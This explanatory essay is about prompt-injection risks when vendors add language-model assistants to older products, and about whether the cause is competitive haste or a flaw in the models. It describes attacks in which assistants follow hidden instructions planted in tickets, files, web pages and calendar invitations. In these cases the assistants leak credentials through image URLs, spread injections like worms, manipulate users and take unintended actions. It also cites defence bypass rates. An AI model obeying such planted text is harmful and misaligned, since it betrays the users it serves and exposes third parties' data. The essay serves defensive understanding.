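# Security costs of hurriedly adding language models to existing software products

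## How a language model is added to an existing product, and how it can be turned against its users

A large language model is a program trained on a very large quantity of text to continue whatever text it receives. OpenAI's ChatGPT made the technology familiar at the end of 2022. Within months, software companies were adding models to products they had designed without them, such as email programs, office suites, customer databases, help desks and website tools. These language-model features often appear as an assistant in a side panel. They can summarise a document or draft a message, and increasingly they can also take actions, such as sending the message or changing a record.

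Outsiders can turn these features against the people who use them. Greshake, Endres and colleagues gave an early systematic account of how this works in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Vendors were then announcing new integrations almost daily, and the researchers complained that this "AI-integration race" had outpaced safety evaluation. Some people in the field blame haste, some blame a flaw in the models that would exist at any pace of release, and others think vendors have the risk under control. All three views assume the same mechanics, which are easier to follow with an invented product as an example.

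For example, a help-desk program first sold in 2012 might let customers write in through a public web form and turn each message into a ticket. Support workers read the tickets, look up accounts and send replies. Years later, the vendor adds an assistant that summarises tickets, looks up customers and drafts replies.

### What the old program did with hostile text

The 2012 program accepts text from strangers, who can type anything into its form, including computer code. Early web programs pasted the customer's words straight into a database command, so a customer who typed a piece of SQL, the database's command language, could make the database run it. This attack is called SQL injection.

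The remedy is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the customer's words to the database separately. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the database engine can then never treat the words as an instruction. The help desk applies the same principle elsewhere. It converts ticket text before display, so that a browser shows any code in it instead of running it, and it issues refunds only when a logged-in worker clicks the button. David C says that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and that a decade of breaches led to the better defaults that followed.

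### One request, step by step

Suppose a support worker has a ticket open and asks the new assistant what the customer wants and whether the problem has come up before.

1. The program begins with the vendor's instructions, a fixed text that the worker never sees. It describes the assistant's job and lists its tools, meaning the functions of the surrounding software that the model can call: here, looking up a customer, searching tickets and saving a draft.
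2. The program adds the worker's question.
3. It fetches the ticket, the customer's earlier tickets and the account record. This fetching is retrieval.
4. It joins all of this into one long text, the context, and passes it to the model.
5. The model continues the text. Its output is either an answer or a request to call a tool, in a format the program recognises.
6. If the output is a tool request, the program runs the function, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. If it is an answer, the program displays it in the worker's browser, along with any links or pictures it contains.

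A feature that goes round the last two steps several times, choosing each next step as it goes, is an agent.

Commercial products work in much the same way. Microsoft says that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office suite, draws on the emails, chats and documents that a user has permission to view, and combines them with the user's current work, such as the meeting the user is in.

The old separation disappears at step 4, where the vendor's instructions, the worker's question and the stranger's ticket become parts of a single text. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), a guide for working engineers, describes the whole exchange as one document that the model keeps extending. A vendor can label the ticket as for information only, but the label is just more text in the same document, and the model may not follow it. Models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, because they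 predict the next piece of text from everything before it and have no separate place for commands.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection exploits this mixture. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions to the model that override the vendor's. On the help desk, the person typing is a support worker who can already open the customer records, so they would gain little beyond a look at the vendor's hidden text. The risk is greater if the vendor puts the same assistant on a public website.

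In indirect prompt injection, an attacker who never interacts with the assistant plants instructions in content that the model will later read for someone else, and the model follows them against that person's interest. Any text that an outsider can write and the model may read is therefore untrusted. On a help desk, this includes most of what the assistant reads.

Greshake and colleagues introduced this attack and tried it in several settings. They built mock applications, mainly on OpenAI's GPT-4, with tools for searching, opening web pages and handling email. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read whatever page a user had open in the Edge browser. They put instructions in a part of the page that browsers do not display, and Bing Chat kept following them as the conversation went on. In one session it got a tester posing as a journalist to reveal a name,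 then urged the tester to follow a link. Bing Chat blocked some instructions when a user typed them but not when they came from a web page. In the mock email program, a poisoned message led the assistant to forward the injection to the user's contacts, much as a computer worm spreads. The mock applications touched no real systems. Most of the demonstrations were single worked examples, which showed that the attack was possible but not how often it would work.

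An attacker could steal account details through the help desk by submitting an ordinary complaint on the public form and adding instructions for any assistant that reads it, in white text on a white background. When a worker opens the ticket and asks for a summary, retrieval brings the whole ticket into the context, including the hidden passage, and the model treats that passage as part of its instructions. It looks up accounts unrelated to the complaint, then ends its summary with an image whose web address points to the attacker's server and contains the account details. The worker's browser automatically requests the image, which sends the details to the attacker, while the worker sees only a sensible summary.

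Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim only has to use the product normally. The picture's address is the exfiltration channel, the route by which data reaches the attacker. Microsoft lists other routes in an account of its own defences: a link that the victim clicks, a tool that writes somewhere public, and a covert signal in which the attacker learns a single bit from whether the model called a tool.

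Real products have failed this way. *Agentic AI and Security* retells an attack on a company whose issue tracker, Jira, automatically received support tickets from the public. A crafted ticket made an assistant search for access credentials and post them in a comment that outsiders could read. *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, published in August 2026 by PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, describes a flaw in Rovo, the assistant that the software company Atlassian offers across its products. PromptArmor hid an instruction in a file that a user uploaded, and Rovo sent the user's tickets and documents to an outside website. PromptArmor says the instruction could also have been hidden in a support ticket. *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a separate Rovo flaw that required the victim to follow one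 crafted link. Atlassian has fixed that flaw. Microsoft's Copilot has had a series of zero-click flaws. The latest are three methods together called ReLeak, which Fadilpašić (2026) reported on December 5 in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*.

### Three conditions

The programmer Simon Willison has collected dozens of such cases. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), he reduces them to three conditions: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. A feature that meets all three is open to data theft, and removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft.

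The 2012 help desk technically met all three conditions already, since it held customer accounts, took in messages from strangers and sent email. This was tolerable because nothing in the software could read a ticket and then act on the request in it. The assistant can, so a vendor can create the danger by adding one, even without new data, a new source of text or a new way to send information out.

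Willison's list of affected products runs from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in mid-2025, with Google Bard, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat in between. He reports that the vendors fixed almost all of these vulnerabilities promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could be stolen, but the model remained as easy to mislead as before.

The three conditions cover only data theft. An attacker might also use the assistant, without needing any private data, to send a fraudulent link to the worker's colleagues. Because the message would come from the worker's own account, it would look trustworthy and pass the usual checks for forged email.

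### The confused deputy and inherited permissions

Tricking a program into misusing its powers is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler there, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user asked the compiler to save debugging output and gave the billing file's name as the destination. Because the compiler had permission to write there, it overwrote the file, and the billing information was lost.

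A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks in this way into using its own authority on their behalf. Hardy's compiler acted with authority from both the company and the user, and could not record whose authority it was using for which file. Hardy also noticed that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong when somebody granted the compiler an extra permission. Similarly, the help desk's look-up function checks that a logged-in worker is asking, which was enough as long as only workers could ask.

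Hardy's remedy was to give the compiler a separate permission for each file, so that it could never apply the company's authority to a user's request. David C doubts that anything equivalent will work for a language model, which he calls an "inherently confusable deputy", and concludes that designers should limit what the deputy can do. He cites a rule from an online discussion between Willison and another developer, under which a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. On the help desk, an assistant reading a stranger's ticket could then do only what the stranger could do. This is a severe restriction, since it would stop the assistant from looking up accounts while it reads tickets.

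Most products instead give the assistant the permissions of the person using it. This offers some protection, because the assistant cannot show workers anything they could not already open. But people can usually open far more than they know about. Suppose that in 2015 a manager shared a folder of refund disputes with all staff, but nobody came across it because they had to know it was there to find it. The assistant searches everything its user may read, so a worker who asks an innocent question about refunds may get an answer from that folder.

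Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks when organisations deploy Microsoft 365 Copilot, and it involves no attacker. In 2024 guidance, Microsoft says that Copilot uses all the data a user can access, which may include widely shared files the user doesn't know about. It attributes the problem to habits such as saving sensitive files in open locations and sharing with large groups for convenience. Microsoft has also written of customers with "years of content governance debt". The customer's administrators are supposed to find and restrict such files, ideally before they switch the assistant on.

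Inherited permissions also determine how much damage a successful attack can do. A model that follows a hidden instruction in a ticket has the same access as the worker who opened it, so the same ticket can do far more damage when a manager opens it than when a trainee does.

### Defences of two kinds

Microsoft divides defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed but cannot rule it out, and deterministic ones, which are design choices that make a particular attack impossible whatever the model outputs.

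Telling the model to ignore instructions inside tickets is a probabilistic defense, as are Microsoft's Spotlighting and filters that scan incoming text for known attacks. Spotlighting marks outside text by putting random delimiters around it, inserting a special character between its words or encoding the whole passage, and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. Willison is scornful of filters that vendors advertise as catching 95% of attacks. If each of 50 differently worded tickets has an independent 5% chance of getting past such a filter, the chance that at least one does is about 92%.

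Real attempts are not independent, though, and published figures give a better idea of the odds. VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026 and has since superseded. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 prompt injection attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. With safeguards, the chance over 200 attempts was still 57.1%. If attempts with a 17.8% success rate were independent, the chance of at least one success would have passed 85% by the tenth, so some scenarios evidently resisted repeated attacks much better than others. The gap between the two environments matters more to a vendor, because a model's good score in one product is weak evidence of its safety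 in another.

A deterministic defence for the help desk would be to block the program from loading pictures from any address the vendor has not approved. The model could still act on the hidden passage, but the data would not leave by that route because the picture would never load. Microsoft did something similar after the researcher Johann Rehberger reported a leak through pictures in one of its products, and later blocked certain untrusted links as well. Such a defence protects only the routes it blocks. Atlassian let administrators turn off web search for Rovo across a whole organisation, but PromptArmor's attack still worked because the setting did not disable the tool that opens web addresses.

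Approval by a person falls somewhere between the two kinds. If the assistant can only draft replies, a worker must press "send" before any message leaves, but the worker may do so without reading the draft.

### Security review, and how the industry records flaws

A security review is the work a vendor does before release to find and remove weaknesses. It consists of threat modelling, testing and approval.

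Threat modelling is a structured attempt to work out on paper how someone could abuse the product. For the help desk, reviewers would list everyone whose words can reach the model, every tool it can call and every place its output can go. David C suggests assuming that an attacker who controls the text has direct access to the tools. Hardy's story is a reason to also recheck old functions, such as the customer look-up, whose safety depended on who could call them. This task is easy to skip when the new feature looks like a small addition. *Agentic AI and Security* lists ordinary questions to ask about any components the vendor has bought from others, such as who maintains them and whether they send data elsewhere.

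Reviewers would test the feature by attacking it before anyone else does. They would plant instructions in tickets, attachments and customer names, and run each attack many times, since an attack that fails once may succeed later. Someone with the power to delay the release would decide whether to approve it. Some risk of injection always remains, so that person has to judge whether the product can tolerate it. If it cannot, David C writes, the product may be a poor use for a language model. He also wants vendors to log the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because attackers usually need several tries and the failed ones can expose them.

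Reviewers also need a standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Microsoft treats a prompt injection as one only when it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user did not intend. A ticket that only makes the assistant write its summary in rhyme would not qualify.

When researchers find a flaw after release, they usually report it privately to the vendor and publish once a fix is out, a practice called coordinated disclosure. This depends on the vendor's cooperation. PromptArmor reported the Rovo flaw to Atlassian on May 23, 2026. Atlassian thanked PromptArmor and gave it a case number, but the flaw was still open when PromptArmor published more than two months later.

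Many flaws receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, made up of the year and a serial number, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. CVE-2025-32711, for example, is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The public list of CVEs is incomplete. Flaws that vendors fixed on their own servers, without any action by customers, have often not received one.

A second system, CVSS (the Common Vulnerability Scoring System), rates severity from 0 to 10. The score depends on factors such as whether an attacker can work over the internet, needs an account, or needs the victim to do something, and how much harm follows. Under version 3.1, a flaw that lets an outsider with no account easily steal confidential data scores 7.5 if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and 6.5 if the victim must first click a link. CVSS measures how bad an attack could be, so a high score isn't evidence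 that anyone has carried one out.

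## The case that competition pushes features out before they are secure

Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in 2023, and vendors have kept adding assistants that read untrusted content since. One explanation is that a vendor loses sales to rivals if it delays a feature for a longer security review, while most of the harm from a flaw falls on its customers and on the people whose data those customers hold. On this view, better engineers would not help much, because the managers who set release dates are responding sensibly to their incentives.

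### What its holders say

A prominent statement of this view comes from a software buyer, Patrick Opet, chief information security officer of the American bank JPMorganChase. In *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (2025), he blamed "fierce competition" among software providers for putting "rapid feature development over robust security". He wrote that this often results in rushed products without comprehensive security built in or switched on by default. Over the previous three years, several of the bank's suppliers had suffered security incidents, and the bank had isolated some of those suppliers from its systems.

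Most of the letter is about online software in general, but Opet's worked example is an AI service that optimises calendars. The customer gives it read-only access to company email through a token, a stored credential that lets one program into another. Anyone who takes over the service can then read the mail too. Opet thinks direct connections like this are dismantling the layers of checks that companies used to put between outside services and internal systems. He asked suppliers to rank security "equal to or above launching new products" and asked other buyers to refuse such connections until something better exists.

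Opet is a customer, so he has good reason to want suppliers to spend more on security. He does not say how many incidents there were or trace any of them to a hurried release. The letter is better evidence that buyers have little power. He complains that companies have little choice but to rely on a small set of providers. If a bank as large as JPMorgan Chase has to appeal to suppliers in public, a small firm is unlikely to negotiate a later release date. *Why JP Morgan Chase's Patrick Opet's letter at RSAC hit a nerve*, a column in SC Media, describes the letter as one of the most talked-about moments of that year's RSA Conference, a large gathering of the security industry.

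In *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025), a post on his blog Schneier on Security, the security technologist Bruce Schneier discussed an attack that used a document shared to a victim's Google Drive. Hidden text in the document told ChatGPT that it was helping a developer who was racing against a deadline, and made it search the drive for access keys and send them out in an image URL. Schneier wrote that "zero agentic AI systems" are secure against such attacks and that most people developing the technology are "just pretending" the problem isn't there.

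If no secure version exists, though, an extra month of review will not produce one. Schneier's complaint is at least as good evidence that the flaw lies in the models as that competition rushes features out. Competition might instead explain why vendors release such features anyway and give them so much access. In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, published on Schneier on Security, Barath Raghavan and Schneier argue that an agent must observe untrusted sources to be useful, so its competitive advantage "is identical to the attack surface". A help-desk assistant that never read tickets from strangers would be much safer, but it would not sell. Vendors that compete by letting their assistants read and do more therefore unintentionally increase how much an attacker can reach.

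Schneier thinks the same forces act on the companies that supply the models. In an August 2026 essay listed in Schneier on Security's *Essays* (2026), he and Nathan Sanders wrote that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic had feared unrestrained corporate development of AI, and that "the same market incentives" then co-opted both companies.

### How an unsafe system comes to look safe

Commercial pressure explains why a vendor might take a risk once. Johann Rehberger, the researcher who reported the picture leak to Microsoft, tries to explain why people stop seeing the risk in his Embrace The Red essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. The term "normalization of deviance", which he borrows from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how an organisation comes to treat a departure from its own rules as normal.

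Rehberger's main example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had data on erosion in cold weather, but managers repeatedly explained the deviation away because earlier flights had succeeded. Rehberger says they mistook the absence of a disaster for evidence that the shuttle was safe.

Rehberger thinks vendors of language-model features are gradually abandoning safety checks. A model's output is unreliable, so the surrounding software should check it before doing anything consequential. A team skips the check as a temporary measure, nothing goes wrong, and the shortcut becomes the usual practice. In time the team also drops human oversight, because "it worked last time". He says the drift is most evident where vendors face competitive pressure and want to save money and be first.

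An uneventful record is poor evidence that a feature is secure. If a feature had a 1% chance each month of suffering a successful attack, it would still have a 79% chance of getting through its first two years without one. The record is even weaker evidence than this calculation suggests, because the calculation assumes that attacks arrive at random. Attackers choose when to start, so two quiet years may only mean that nobody had yet found the product worth attacking.

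Rehberger observes that vendors now promote agents while warning users that those agents may compromise their machines. For example, ArnoldIT's *Microsoft Demonstrates Its Commitment to Security. Right, Copilot* (2025) relays an Ars Technica report that Microsoft warned in November 2025 that an experimental Windows agent could infect devices and steal data. The agent's features, called Copilot Actions, are off by default. It is debatable whether this counts as deviance. A company that labels a feature experimental and leaves it off has at least told users about the danger, but it has also left the decision to people who are less able to judge that danger.

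Rehberger's essay argues from products and published exploits, which cannot show what anyone said in the meetings where a vendor approved a release. Readers therefore cannot tell whether an engineer weighed a risk and accepted it or stopped noticing it. A lack of reported harm is also some evidence of safety, though only a little. Willison (2025), in a note also titled *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, said the essay addressed his own worry about whether anyone will care about prompt injection without headline-grabbing cases of it doing real economic harm.

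### Anderson's economics

The theory behind this view predates language models by two decades. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that insecurity comes at least as much from perverse incentives as from missing technology. The paper helped to start a field of research, though Anderson wrote in a later memoir, *Security Economics*, that the field's origins were more complex than that.

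Anderson began with cash machines. In the United States, when a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security, because they spent the money more effectively. Anderson concluded that trouble is likely wherever the party able to protect a system is not the party who suffers when it fails.

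Only the vendor of a help-desk product can decide what its assistant may read and where the assistant's output may go. But when a malicious ticket gets the assistant to reveal account details, the account holders suffer most. They didn't choose the software and have probably never heard of the vendor.

Anderson argued that software markets tend to produce one dominant firm because a product is worth more to each user when more people use it, the first copy costs a great deal and later copies almost nothing, and customers find it expensive to switch. Getting into the market early therefore matters enormously. He described the Microsoft philosophy of "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version ..." as "perfectly rational behaviour" in many such markets, although cynics attributed it to Bill Gates's character. He added that a platform needs outside developers to write programs for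 it, and compulsory security would make their work harder, so the vendor of a new platform has a reason to leave it out.

*Talent Isn't a Security Strategy*, on the blog Unmitigated Risk, is by someone who worked on versions 3 and 4 of Internet Explorer in the 1990s, when Microsoft was racing Netscape for control of the browser market. Microsoft bet heavily on ActiveX, which let websites use software components that the company had designed for use inside Windows and never meant to expose to untrusted sites. The post describes a feeling of déjà vu on watching researchers demonstrate an attack on Gemini, Google's assistant. A poisoned calendar invitation had planted instructions in the assistant's long-term memory, and when the user later asked for a summary and said "thanks", Gemini opened the shutters of the user's home. In both cases a company let strangers reach functions that had been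 safe when only insiders could call them, which is the error in Hardy's story of the compiler. This is one person's memory, but it places the ActiveX decision inside a company that was racing a competitor at the time.

Of Anderson's arguments, the one about early entry applies least clearly to language-model features in established products, because Anderson was describing a contest for a new market. A help desk on sale since 2012 already has its customers, and the difficulty of switching should keep them there long enough for its vendor to do a proper review. The vendor may still fear that a rival's assistant will give customers their first good reason in years to leave. The argument about who suffers the losses applies to these features almost unchanged.

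So does his argument about what buyers can see, which he took from the economist George Akerlof. Suppose a market has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain, and the price falls to $1,000 once buyers notice.

A buyer comparing help desk products can watch the assistant summarise a ticket but can't see whether the vendor tested it against hostile ones. A vendor that spent a month on such tests would release later or charge more, and a demonstration would not show the benefit. Independent evaluation is the usual remedy, but Anderson was sceptical of it because a vendor that pays the evaluator can shop around for whoever will give its product "the easiest ride".

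Buyers care about security. The Economist's *AI agents lie, cheat and steal* reports a claim by Cyera, a data security company, that lack of trust has "stalled" the adoption of AI. Cyera has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells protection against data leaks. Even if the claim is right, general distrust of agents does not reward careful vendors unless buyers can tell which agents are more secure. Otherwise, buyers will mark all of them down, as they did with the cars.

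### Selling first and fixing later

Software vendors can also repair a product after selling it. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a firm that chooses when to release a product and how much to invest in patching it afterwards. A carmaker that recalls a model pays for every car, whereas a software company writes a patch once and copies it to everyone at almost no cost, so the cost per customer falls as the market grows. This gives the company a reason to release a buggier product early and fix it later, when more people are using it. The two choices also reinforce each other, because a firm that has invested more in its ability to patch can enter the market sooner.

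The researchers then added a rival to their model. When two firms compete in it, the one whose product customers value more always enters the market earlier than a monopolist would, and its product has more bugs at first. This matches the claim by critics of the AI race that competition leads firms to release products earlier and with lower initial quality.

Neither paper estimates the cost of a single decision, but invented figures can illustrate it. Suppose the help-desk assistant is ready except for one more week of security review. Waiting would cost the vendor $200,000, and the review would reduce total expected losses from flaws, including the vendor's own, by $500,000. The vendor bears 20% of such losses, through refunds, emergency repairs and lost business, and its customers and the people in their records bear the rest.

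The vendor would avoid $100,000 in losses by waiting but give up $200,000, so it ships, even if nobody at the company is ignorant or reckless. For everyone combined, waiting would have saved $500,000 at a cost of $200,000, so shipping leaves them $300,000 worse off.

Now let the vendor bear 50% of the losses. The same week of review saves it $250,000, which exceeds the cost of delay by $50,000, and it waits. The decision changes at a share of 40%. More generally, a vendor waits only if

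share of losses it bears × losses the review prevents > cost of the delay.

If a vendor bears 20% of the losses from security flaws and a week of review costs it $200,000, the vendor gains from the review only when it prevents more than $1 million in losses. Counting everyone's losses, the review is worthwhile once it prevents more than $200,000.

A monopolist with a 20% share would make the same choice, because this calculation doesn't include a rival. Competition affects the choice by adding to the cost of delay. Suppose that $150,000 of the vendor's $200,000 is business that would go to a rival that ships on time. If both companies waited, neither would take those sales from the other. Each would give up only $50,000 and save $100,000, so both would gain from the review even at a 20% share. But each would do better still by shipping while the other waited, and since neither can trust the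 other to wait, both ship. Making vendors bear more of the losses and binding all of them to the same delay are therefore two distinct remedies.

### Signs of the pressure on ordinary vendors

The companies adding assistants to older products have made commitments that discourage delay. In January 2025 Microsoft added Copilot to its Microsoft 365 subscriptions for households and raised the American price by $3 a month. Existing subscribers paid the higher price when they renewed, unless they found and chose a cheaper version without Copilot. That October, Australia's competition regulator sued Microsoft, alleging that it had not properly told about 2.7 million customers that the cheaper version existed. Google had sold Gemini to business users of Workspace, its office suite, as an optional extra, but in January 2025 it included the assistant in the standard plans and raised their price. Salesforce,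 which sells customer databases, announced in September 2024 a goal of one billion agents by the end of 2025, which investors could hold it to.

Bundling worsens the problem that buyers cannot see quality. Customers who distrust an assistant sold separately can decline to buy it, and the vendor sees the lost sales. If the assistant comes with a word processor, they have to find a setting that turns it off, switch plans, or give up the word processor. Turning it on by default also exposes people who never asked for it, and leaves their administrators to find out what it can access.

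These facts show that the three companies had a motive to rush, but not that any of them cut a review short. A company that thought its assistant was both safe and valuable might have priced it the same way.

### The reply: early release has benefits too

The sums above left out the benefit to users. Suppose a week without the assistant would lose them time savings worth $400,000 more than they pay for it. Waiting would then leave everyone together $100,000 worse off, and the vendor would be right to ship, even though it bears only 20% of the losses.

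In *Sell First, Fix Later* (2006), the journal version of Arora and colleagues' economic model of patching, a monopolist releases its product later and with fewer bugs than is best for society. Presumably a firm without rivals gains little from hurrying, while its future users wait. In the earlier version, they noted the irony that the firm whose product starts out buggier serves its customers better overall, since customers can use the product sooner and get better support afterwards. Anyone who cites this model against the AI race therefore has to accept that some haste is good in the model.

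Releasing software also helps vendors find flaws. August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, observe that software producers increasingly use customers' error reports to discover defects. Outside researchers similarly find security flaws, and vendors promptly fixed almost all of those on Willison's list. In another economic model, from *The Effect of Liability and Patch Release on Software Security*, patching can improve welfare as long as patches cost little for customers to apply or for the vendor to develop. An assistant that runs on the vendor's servers meets the first condition because customers don't have to apply patches themselves.

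This argument is good for releasing software with ordinary bugs, but weaker for releasing a feature that can leak data. Customers report problems they notice, and the victim of a zero-click attack doesn't notice it. A patch also cannot retrieve data that has already leaked. The people whose records leak gain little from an early release, because saving a support worker's time doesn't benefit them.

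Anderson gives a reason to doubt that extra testing achieves much, before or after release. He imagines a product with a million bugs, an attacker who can spend 1,000 hours a year looking for them and a defender who can spend 10 million. After a year the attacker has found one bug and the defender 100,000, but there is only a 10% chance that the attacker's bug is among them. (On Anderson's own assumptions the figures should be about 10,000 and 1%, which strengthens his point.) One exception he mentions is a single fix that removes many bugs at once. Refusing to load pictures from unapproved addresses is such a fix, and a reviewer can insist on it without having found a working attack. Review time is therefore best spent questioning the design.

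### What the view predicts

If competition is the main cause, vendors should keep repeating mistakes after the remedy is public, because the remedy takes time or makes the feature less useful. Repeated problems alone would prove little, since a flaw in the models would also lead to new attacks however slowly vendors released features. The relevant evidence is cases in which a vendor left open an attack route that an already published and easily implemented design choice would have closed.

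The view also predicts that vendors will behave differently when they bear more of the losses, even if the models do not improve. The precedent is cash machines, where customers of American and British banks used much the same technology under different rules of proof. Courts and insurers will largely decide how losses are shared, and TidBITS's *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents* quotes Schneier's warning of "disastrous incentives" if businesses may blame faulty AI. If vendors that paid in full for their failures kept releasing the same flaws at the same rate, haste would be the wrong explanation.

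## The case that the flaw lies in the models, not in the haste

Suppose the help-desk vendor had ignored its rivals and spent an extra year on its assistant. It could have tested the assistant against thousands of malicious tickets, rewritten its instructions to the model and bought a better filter. Some security specialists think a stranger could still have gotten the model to follow a planted instruction, because the weakness is in the models themselves and no vendor knows how to remove it.

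Companies that build these systems say much the same. Microsoft calls indirect prompt injection "an inherent risk" of the way modern models work, and says that reliably detecting it is an open research problem. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), an article about the agent in its web browser, says the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Both companies have an interest in this conclusion, because a vendor is harder to blame for a flaw that it cannot fix. But David C, whose agency sells no assistants, also thinks there is a good chance that developers will never properly fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection.

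### Why SQL injection had a cure

Suppose the 2012 help desk looks up customers by surname, and a careless programmer builds the database command by pasting in whatever the visitor typed:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

A visitor who types `Smith' OR 'a'='a` closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true. The database then returns every customer.

With a parameterised query, the program sends the command with a gap in it:

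`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = ?`

The database works out the structure of the command from this text alone and puts the visitor's words into the gap afterwards. If a visitor tries the same trick now, the database treats everything they typed as a surname, searches for a customer with that name, and finds nobody.

David C sees the same pattern in other classic flaws. In cross-site scripting, a browser runs code that a stranger typed into a web page. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more input into a region of memory than the region can hold, and an attacker can use the excess to take control. In each case the machine handles data and instructions differently, and a good remedy enforces that difference. Some Arm processors, for example, can tag memory with its purpose and enforce the tags.

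Engineers can't enforce a separation between instructions and data inside a language model, because everything in its context feeds the same prediction. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a sentence telling the model to approve it for interview. The model has to read the CV to score it, and the hidden sentence affects its prediction just as the rest of the CV does. Labels on the outside text only make some outputs more likely than others, whereas a database applies fixed rules.

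It's also hard to say what a perfect separation of instructions from data would look like. A customer might write, "Please answer in French, and don't call before Monday." Those are instructions from a stranger, and a good assistant should take them into account when it drafts the reply. As Microsoft observes, developers put text into a model's input because it may influence the output. They want the customer's wishes to shape the draft without letting the customer direct the assistant's tools, and no rule of grammar distinguishes the two kinds of influence. There is also no faulty file reader to repair, since an injection can be in a plain text file, an image or a recording.

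This argument shows that the cure for SQL injection does not work for models, but it does not show that no cure exists. David C limits his claim to current models. The history of SQL injection also partly supports those who blame haste. Researchers described the attack a decade or more before its peak, but few of the websites that depended on SQL had dealt with it by the peak, so it was still doing damage a decade after engineers learned how to prevent it.

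### Teaching a model whom to obey

Developers have tried to train something like the missing separation into the models. They teach a model an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the vendor's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything in fetched text. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) credits Wallace and others with formalising the method in 2024.

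For the help desk, a developer might prepare thousands of examples in which a ticket asks for something that the vendor's instructions forbid. Training on these examples makes the model more likely to respond properly instead of obeying the ticket. If the examples are varied enough, the model also learns to ignore hostile passages it was not trained on.

OpenAI continuously trains the browser agent in Atlas this way. It used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to train another language model as an attacker. The attacker tests an injection on a simulated copy of the agent and revises the injection based on the copy's reasoning and actions before settling on a final version. OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacks that worked. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a malicious email in the inbox led the agent to send the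 user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

This lowers the risk, but the ranking is only a learned tendency, and nothing in the model guarantees it will hold for a given ticket. The ranking also helps only when the model detects a conflict. If a ticket describes a harmful step as a normal part of answering customers, the model may treat the step as something the worker wants.

One way to measure how well a model separates instructions from data is to give it the same instruction twice, once in the user's request and once inside a document it is only supposed to summarise. A model with perfect separation would follow the instruction in the request and never in the document. If a model followed 100 instructions in requests and 30 of the same ones in documents, its separation would be 70%. *Can LLMs separate instructions from data?*, a 2025 conference paper by Zverev and colleagues,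 addresses how to define and measure this separation. Microsoft cites it as evidence that well-designed vendor instructions make indirect injection less likely.

### What happened when researchers attacked the defences

If the flaw lies in the models, even careful defences should fail. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences, most from published research, in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the defences' designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had generally tested against fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search and reinforcement learning, and also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. Against most of the defences, over 90% of their attacks succeeded.

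Some of the 12 defences were meant to stop users from obtaining forbidden material. The table shows results only for the defences against prompt injection for which the researchers measured how often an automated attacker could misdirect the model.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
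| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task a second time without the user's request and compares tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often, as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign. A vendor that ran only these standard tests could therefore have spent months on its review and still released the feature with false confidence.

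MetaSecAlign is the entry in the table closest to an instruction hierarchy, since it also works by training. Nasr and colleagues found that most of their automated attacks on trained defences imitated the vendor's instructions. The models had been trained to follow text of that kind, and outsiders could write it too.

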